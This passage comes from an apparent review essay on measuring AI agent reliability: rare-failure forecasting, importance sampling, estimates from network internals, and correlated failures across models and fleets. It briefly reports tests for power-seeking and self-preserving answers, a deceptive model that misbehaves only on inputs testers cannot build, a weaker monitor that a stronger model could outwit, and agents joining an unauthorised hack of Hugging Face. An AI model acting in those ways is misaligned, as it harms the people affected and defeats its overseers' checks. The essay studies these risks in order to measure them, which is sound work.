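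None of these metrics measures how often an agent fails in use. Outcome consistency, for instance, gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task every time. This is deliberate, because the metrics are meant to separate reliability from capability, but it means a high score isn't evidence that failures are rare.

Pan, Hong and Xie are more optimistic about the established methods. They want engineers to define failures in advance, including unsafe actions that lead to correct answers, and to specify the conditions under which a claim applies. Operators would then record each failure and the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. For agents, exposure could be measured in task-hours or tool calls. Retraining a model or tightening its permissions would count as a repair, and engineers would compare failure rates before and after. If a prompt,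 model or tool changed, they would retest the affected parts.

Pan, Hong and Xie used the California data to fit a trend in disengagements per mile for each company. The rate fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI, while Zoox showed no clear change. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this extra variation, they couldn't distinguish Waymo's trend from zero. Ordinary reliability methods can handle some departures from independence, then, if someone has recorded the exposure, which here is miles driven.

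The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Rabanser and colleagues say they agree with a purely formal approach on direction but differ on the order of the work, and they expect measurement and formal definitions to develop together. Pan, Hong and Xie adopt their four dimensions and add two: whether operators can detect and reverse failures, and whether they can audit and constrain the system. Pan, Hong and Xie concede that nobody has yet published long-term field records for agents with the exposure their models need.

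Which side is right probably depends on the agent. An airline whose agent only handles refunds can define a wrong refund, count the requests and keep the software fixed for a month, so the classical definition seems usable. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant that browses the web for millions of people, because last month's mix of tasks may be a poor guide to next month's. Even then, it would be worth recording the number of tasks and tool calls. Public registries of agent incidents list many failures but not how much use produced them, so they can't provide a failure rate for any profile.

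## Measuring rare failures of a single model

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and each trial shows only that the model didn't fail that time. A language model's token probabilities can provide more information. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so a harmless answer may come from a query that had a 1% chance of producing a harmful one or from a query that had a one-in-a-billion chance. Researchers have found ways to extrapolate from these chances of harm, to measure them with fewer samples, and in simple cases to calculate them from a network's internals. Each method reduces the testing needed but relies on an assumption or on access that outside testers often lack.

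### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries gives 1,000 such probabilities, even if the model never showed the behaviour during the test. The largest of them can be used to estimate the highest probabilities in a much bigger set of queries.

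Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because they can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, the score is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%, and it has no upper limit. The method assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail (the extreme-value case ξ = 0), which would make the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score fall in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores, the top 1% in a test of 1,000 queries, and extends it to rarer queries.

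On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. Between these two thresholds, −log₁₀ p shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

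| Share of queries above the level | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Among 100,000 queries, a model that refused all 1,000 test queries could then be expected to encounter one that it answers harmfully about 1.7% of the time, or once in 60 tries. This forecast is rough because, with only ten scores, the slope of the line has a standard error of about a third of its value, even if the tail is exactly exponential. An error of that size would change the 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%.

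Jones and colleagues forecast two main kinds of risk from the line. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries, and it matters more if attackers can find the most effective query and repeat it. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure among n answers, which matters more if even one failure is unacceptable. In the earlier example of a million answers that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the aggregate risk is 63%, while the worst-query risk is only 0.0001%.

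### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and their base models (the versions before Anthropic trained them as assistants). Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers measured the chance that the tested model would reply to a query with one particular sentence containing harmful information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their baseline was a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the tail.

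| Forecast | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These are mean errors in powers of ten, so forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for the log-normal fit. The second row uses the probability of a keyword rather than of the whole sentence. The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method gives no range of uncertainty, so a user can't tell whether a given forecast is close or far off. When the number of queries tested rose from 100 to 1,000, the mean error of the straight-line forecasts fell from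 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal fit barely improved.

The straight-line fit underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time and the log-normal fit 72% of the time. The method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds, so even a perfect forecast would fall below the worst of n queries 63% of the time, rather than the 50% that Jones and colleagues treat as ideal. The straight-line forecasts evidently tend to be too high, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

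The probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure because it excludes the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted those containing a key term. The mean error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 powers of ten for sets of up to 10,000 queries. However, 100 answers are too few to measure elicitation probabilities much below 1%, so this experiment mostly covers behaviour that isn't very rare.

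They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The mean error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The mean error in those cases was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit.

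In all of these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in deployment would cover six. Attackers also change their queries in response to the model, and extrapolating from old queries cannot predict those changes.

A later paper, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), fine-tunes agents so that a fixed forecasting method based on extreme-value theory works better on them. Training splits each set of tasks at random into a small set for making the forecast and a large one that stands in for deployment. Predictable agents would make testing much more useful, but they aren't necessarily safer. Checking them with a second forecasting method could help show whether the training has only taught them to suit the first.

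### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts of this kind need each query's elicitation probability, which is expensive to measure when it is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that refuses less often, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and q(x) is the altered model's, the estimate from k answers is

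(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h(x) is 1 if a judge (here another language model) rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so 20% of the time. A sample of 500 answers has only a 5% chance of including a harmful one if it comes from the original model, but would include about 100 if it comes from the altered model. If each of those 100 answers is 2,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, and the estimated rate for the original model is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

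In practice the ratios vary between answers, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the two models match. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the altered model almost never gives, most estimates will be about half the true value. Occasionally one of these answers will appear with a very large weight and push the estimate far too high. Making the altered model as harmful as possible is therefore a mistake. Angell and colleagues adjust its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) only as far as is useful. They also blend its token probabilities with the original's, or let it write only the opening of an answer before the original takes over.

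The method was tested on five small open models with 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. For most requests, 1,000 reweighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 direct ones. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

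The evidence is weaker for the rarest behaviour. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 directly sampled answers will include no harmful one 37% of the time, and the comparison left out requests for which that happened. One estimate in the paper is 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling couldn't realistically confirm.

The 10,000 direct answers per request are informative in themselves, because most safety tests take only one or a few.

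| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each request gets one answer, built from the most likely token at each step, but they differ by 10 percentage points when each request gets 10,000 answers. These percentages are the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, so a request that produced one counts the same as a request that produced thousands.

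They are also very sensitive to judge errors that would be too rare to notice in an ordinary test. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even for a perfectly safe model. False alarms probably don't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

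Even a precise estimate for one query may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. Still, it shows how importance sampling can estimate the risk of each tested query, and extrapolation can then use those estimates to predict the risk from untested ones.

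The method's largest practical obstacle is that it needs the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so an outside tester can't apply it to a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during the test, and that severe ones may be dangerous when the model is an agent. A payment or a deleted database may be harder to undo than a harmful paragraph, so such tests need a secure sandbox.

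Other researchers have tried to estimate rare failures without using an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more general framework. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so it is less clear how well the framework works for safety failures.

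### Estimates from a model's internals

Reweighting works only if the altered model produces some failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024) proposes describing the distribution of a network's inputs and calculating how each layer transforms it. The last layer belongs to the catastrophe detector, so the final distribution gives the probability of triggering it. In the simplest version, the calculation tracks only the averages of the activations and how they vary together.

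The document gives an example in which a detector triggers only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs, an estimate that assumes the features are independent is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. If one underlying cause activates all 20, the true probability is 1%, and the estimate is wrong by 38 orders of magnitude. Faults shared by agents in a fleet cause the same problem for estimates that assume the agents fail independently.

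ARC acknowledged that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments, and it called layer-by-layer modelling "fundamentally flawed". One reason is that the calculation discards information about how earlier layers produced their results. If two layers compute the same complicated yes-or-no function of the input, they always agree, but the method treats their results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree. ARC also didn't know how to build an adequate catastrophe detector. Its default plan was to have a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger model's actions, which fails if the stronger model can find harmful actions that the weaker one cannot recognise.

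*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. The experiments used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code. The true rates, established with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would usually miss the event.

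The importance-sampling methods changed the inputs rather than the model, favouring inputs that made the target token more likely. The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, split each sample's activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than a constant guess.

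Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to pursue methods that don't search for examples. A model could output a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. Finding an input that produces a chosen code would be practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the code's probability as zero. But that probability is easy to estimate by treating every code as equally likely. A deceptive model that misbehaves only on inputs its testers can't construct would present a similar problem, though its probability of misbehaving would be much harder to estimate.

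The ranking of methods depends partly on how researchers score errors. Wu and Hilton's score penalizes a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores by adjusting each method's estimates using the known true rates, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method overestimated them. The paper's new method, which explores the space of activations in stages, did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third when the score penalized both kinds of error equally. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination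 method did best because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator therefore has to decide how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm before choosing an estimator.

ARC has since had a clearer success on a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied basic neural networks with random weights. Its method tracks the activations' averages, their variation and how far they depart from a bell curve, without running any inputs through the network. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. It still beat sampling and three other baselines down to about 1 in 50 million.

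This is progress, but the networks were untrained and their inputs followed a known normal distribution. On a related task, estimating average outputs, the method lost some of its advantage in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers it could do worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues say that trained networks remain a key challenge because training gives the weights a structure that their calculation leaves out. They suggest using information from the training process to account for that structure. No estimate of this kind can yet support a decision to release a language model.

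### From one model to a population

All three approaches estimate how often one model shows a yes-or-no behaviour. That rate can give the expected number of failures in a population if the test queries are representative and the agents don't interact, but it doesn't measure the damage from each failure or from many at once.

In principle an evaluator could define the behaviour as "the population loses more than $1 million today" and apply the same methods. Extrapolation would need many population runs, because each run gives only one point for fitting the line. Importance sampling would have to multiply the ratios for every answer by every agent. Even if each agent's ratio typically varied by only 10%, the product for 1,000 independent agents would typically vary by a factor of more than 20 in either direction, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Splitting methods avoid these ratios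 and are more promising for simulated populations. Calculations from internals would have to account for the messages, files and websites through which agents affect each other, which lie outside any one network.

Elicitation probabilities do contain some information about joint failures. Suppose two models each have an average failure rate of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of failing on any query, while the second always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest. If 1,000 agents running either model each receive a different, unrelated query, about ten fail. If all 1,000 read the same web page, about ten agents running the first model still fail, but agents running the second all fail on one page in a hundred and never on the others. For a population of identical agents, worst-query risk is therefore the share expected to fail if they all received the worst query at once.

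## Shared causes that make agents fail together

Agents that never communicate can still fail on the same day. They may run on the same faulty model update, read the same poisoned web page or follow the same mistaken instruction. The correlation between agents' failures is the usual measure of how close a population comes to the synchronised fleet, whose agents always fail together.

### Correlation and the effective number of agents

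Suppose each of N agents fails on a given day with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 1% and ρ at 0.01, this is about 0.02%, twice the figure for independent agents. So if one agent has failed, the chance that a given other agent has also failed is about 2% instead of 1%.

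This looks negligible, but a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. Adding up all the variances and covariances gives the variance of K, the number of failures in a day:

Var(K) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days, a correlation ρ of 0.01 between agents raises the standard deviation of the number of daily failures from 3.1 to about 10.4. An evaluator who watched only two agents would struggle to detect the shared cause, because both would fail on the same day about once in 5,000 days, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

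Correlation also reduces how much an evaluator learns from each agent. The share of agents that fail in a day, K/N, has a variance of p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. With n independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of agents:

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In this example, a thousand agents are worth about 91 independent ones. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so when ρ is 0.01, even a million agents would be worth no more than 100 independent ones. When ρ is 0.7, the limit is about 1.4.

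### Equal correlations with different worst days

The effective number matches the variance of K but not the rest of its distribution. Two more invented fleets, each with 1,000 agents, illustrate this. In the uneven fleet, no agent fails on half of the days, chosen at random, and each agent has an independent 2% chance of failing on the other half. In the fragile fleet, each agent has an independent 0.99% chance of failing on ordinary days, but on about one day in 9,800 a fault stops all of them.

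| | Uneven fleet | Fragile fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean daily failures | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two agents | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 99% quantile | 30 | 18 |
| 99.99% quantile | 37 | 1,000 |

Over ten years, the fragile fleet has a 31% chance of at least one day on which every agent fails. The uneven fleet will almost never have more than 60 failures in a day. To tell the two fleets apart, an evaluator needs to know how often large groups of agents fail together. The correlation between pairs of agents doesn't determine that.

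The correlation is also hard to measure. Nearly all of the fragile fleet's correlation comes from the rare day when everything stops. A 100-day test has a 99% chance of missing such a day, and if it does, the measured correlation will be close to zero.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often model the shared cause directly. The beta-factor model splits each component's failure probability p into a shared part, βp, for failures that disable every component at once, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. The fragile fleet follows this model with β at about 1%. When failures are rare, β is nearly equal to the correlation ρ.

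Suppose three agents do the same job and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. If 5% of each agent's failures come from a shared cause that makes them all fail at once, all three fail together about 5 times in 100,000, which is 50,000 times as often. Adding agents barely lowers this rate. With ten agents, all would fail together once in 10³⁰ attempts if failures were independent, but still about 5 times in 100,000 with the shared cause.

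Redundancy is still worth having in this example. A majority vote among the three agents is wrong about 53 times in a million, 19 times less often than one agent alone. If the agents failed independently, the vote would be wrong more than 300 times less often than one agent.

The beta-factor model's main simplification is to assume that a shared cause always disables every component in a group. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the more detailed model that the US nuclear industry uses, which estimates what share of failure events disable exactly two components in a group, exactly three, and so on. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, the estimated share that disable both is about 1.1% for all failures and 3.5% for failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or heat. Only 69 of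 the 405 shared-cause events recorded from 1997 to 2020 disabled a whole group, so the beta-factor model's assumption is pessimistic for this equipment.

These estimates are based on decades of records pooled from many plants. They are becoming harder to update because shared-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that the industry may need a new estimation method. AI developers have published no comparable data, so any value of β for a population of agents is currently an assumption.

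### Programs written independently

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared causes of failure through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

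Twenty-seven students at two American universities each independently wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and about half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

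Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and the researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misstated what they did.

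A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains why separate teams aren't enough. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the model to AI agents that write code and agents that check it. If b(x) is the chance that the writer makes an error on task x, and t(x) is the chance that the checker would miss it, then the chance that an error gets past both is

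E[b(X)] × E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X)).

Suppose 5% of tasks are hard. The writer makes an error on 20% of hard tasks, the checker misses 20% of those errors, and neither fails on easy tasks. Each then has an average failure rate of 1%. If their failures were independent, an error would get through on one task in 10,000. The true figure is 5% × 20% × 20%, or one in 500. If the checker failed only on tasks the writer found easy, no errors would get through. Littlewood and Miller made this point about deliberately varied methods, which can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would.

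Ghanem also proposes testing the covariance by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's own errors with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. In the example, these rates are 20% and 1%. A ratio near 1 would suggest independence.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents. They used 23 models, each in one of five agent systems, and had each model attempt the program in three languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

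More than half of the programs (27) never failed. The rest often had the same errors. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents had confused the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language didn't remove the problem, because 419 inputs made at least two programs fail in each of the three languages.

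The researchers then tried every possible majority vote among three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, which they present as strong evidence for the method. Much of that improvement comes from one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures, and removing it alone would lower the single-program average to about 173. Voting corrects a fault that only one member has, so the worst group failed only 419 times. It does little when two members share a fault, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for votes.

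A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages. Single programs that had passed a basic check averaged 0.88 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect. Voting among three programs raised this to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the share fell to 27% for three and 24% for five. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference.

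Yet votes among five programs from one model were more reliable, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. This is presumably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic check, and so supplied most of the single-model groups. A group of good programs with similar faults can be more reliable than a more varied group of worse ones.

### Shared errors across language models

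*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models, covering more than 350, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, which mostly offered ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random.

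Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. So buying the best model from each of several providers may yield less diversity than the list of providers suggests. (Part of this might come from the tests, since a mistake in the answer key makes good models look wrong in the same way.)

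These percentages can't serve as ρ in the formulas above, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring joint harm with a simulated job market, in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of that agreement is desirable, because a poor candidate should do badly everywhere, but it also leaves good candidates whom the models misjudge with few other chances of an interview.

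In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between agents' errors. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B took turns betting on which of two answers to a question was true, and the market price combined their bets. ρ was 0.70, so by the formula above the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 didn't improve accuracy, and the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. On any given question, the agents were all correct or all wrong much more often than independent forecasters would be.

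The agents could see the market price before betting, so some of the correlation might have come from following each other. But the correlation was still 0.59 when copies of the same model answered separately. Across four model families, it averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Mixing models therefore helped, though ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

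Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the answers raters prefer. In a family of models released before and after this stage, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a large one. It also raised the large version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so each copy improved but adding more copies helped less. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

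It would be a mistake to apply a correlation of 0.70 to the thousand-agent fleet, where it would imply a standard deviation of about 83. These agents were wrong about 30% of the time, on questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions, and rare failures may be more or less correlated than frequent ones. More importantly, every agent received the same question. Agents that serve different customers mostly receive different tasks, so their failures should be much less correlated unless something affects all of them at once. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the value of a second opinion than of the daily harm from a fleet.

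### Predicting which models fail together

If a provider's name is a poor guide to diversity, an operator needs another way to choose models, such as comparing the texts they produce. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this approach in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, because texts with a similar structure compress well together. To remove the effects of length and of the characters used, they subtracted the value expected for the same texts with their bytes shuffled.

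They then checked which pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with more diverse texts shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), so the link is real but modest. The correlation roughly halved with two stronger measures of meaning. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted which models would fail together.

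The practical benefit was also modest. Among all possible groups of five models, the 200 most diverse gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. All five members were wrong together on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100, which is the figure that matters most to an operator mainly worried about total failure.

Tieman and Markou tested only question answering and left agents with tools to later work, but their motivating example is a 2026 incident in which hundreds of agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had authorised the attack, and few of the agents refused to join in. A shared disposition to go along may partly explain this, but the agents were also coordinating, and failures that spread from one agent to another can produce the same pattern.

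### A vote among three models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to a working system. An agent reads the European Chemicals Agency's web page for a substance and lists the official hazard statements. The researchers ran this agent on three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and kept every hazard statement that a majority reported. Each model processed nine substances ten times, for 270 calls in total, three of which were lost to server errors.

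| | Failures, one hazard statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but it didn't clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which had none. Simple arithmetic predicts this result for one strong model and two weak ones. If Gemini and Qwen fail independently at the rates observed for substances with several statements, they fail together about 4% of the time and can outvote a correct GPT-5-mini. The 4% figure slightly overstates the risk, because the two models must make the same error to outvote it. By this calculation, voting would be better than GPT-5-mini alone only if GPT-5-mini failed more than about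 8% of the time. The case for voting is stronger for an operator who doesn't know in advance which model is best, because voting guards against having chosen Qwen.

The shared-cause term had little effect when Tunctürk and colleagues predicted the vote's failure rate from the individual models' results. Assuming that all of the best model's failures were shared raised the upper end of the prediction only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The best model seldom fails, so their version of the beta-factor model has few failures to treat as shared. The program that counts the votes could matter more, because the vote would have almost no advantage over Gemini if that program failed 5% of the time. The only failure they observed in the vote came from a related weakness. A server error removed Gemini's answer and Qwen left out a hazard statement, so the two remaining models couldn't form a majority for including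 it.

The study's sample is very small. Ten runs on one substance aren't ten independent trials, and the study puts the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. All of Gemini's failures, for instance, came from a single substance. When substances were counted instead of calls, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5%, and the range predicted for the vote became 4.8–40.7%. The study can't show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable, and it provides little evidence about correlation. Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, while independence predicts about three such runs. With so few substances, this difference could easily be chance.

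### The value of diversity

The evidence fairly consistently favors mixing models. Different models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, and a vote among them protects against a fault that only one has. But the gains are much smaller than they would be if the models' errors were independent. As Ghanem points out, models from different companies typically learn from overlapping public data, so changing the vendor removes only some of the shared causes. Checks that don't rely on a language model, such as a fixed spending limit or a formal proof, may be more independent because they don't share its blind spots, but they cover only the faults they were designed for.

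When agents in a fleet do separate jobs, diversity among them limits how many one fault can reach. Insurers face the same issue when many customers depend on one supplier, and call it accumulation risk. Suppose an operator splits the synchronised fleet equally between two models with unrelated faults, each of which strikes on 1% of days. The mean stays at 10 failures a day. Failures occur on almost twice as many days, so an operator for whom any failure is unacceptable would be worse off. But nearly all of those days involve 500 agents instead of 1,000, and expected shortfall at 99% falls from 1,000 to 505.

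The choice is harder if the second model is less reliable. If its fault occurs on 2% of days, the mean rises from 10 to 15, while expected shortfall is still only 510. If harms are additive, an operator who minimises expected harm would keep the single model. An operator who could survive losing 500 agents in a day but not 1,000 would use both models despite the extra failures, provided the two models' faults are unrelated.

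## Failures that spread from agent to agent

A wrong account number in a shared file can lead a second agent to pay the wrong person and a third to report that the payment went through. This failure spreads because agents act on each other's output, whereas the shared faults in the previous section affect many agents without any contact between them. Researchers call a chain of such failures a cascade. Its growth depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers.

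### A branching model of cascades

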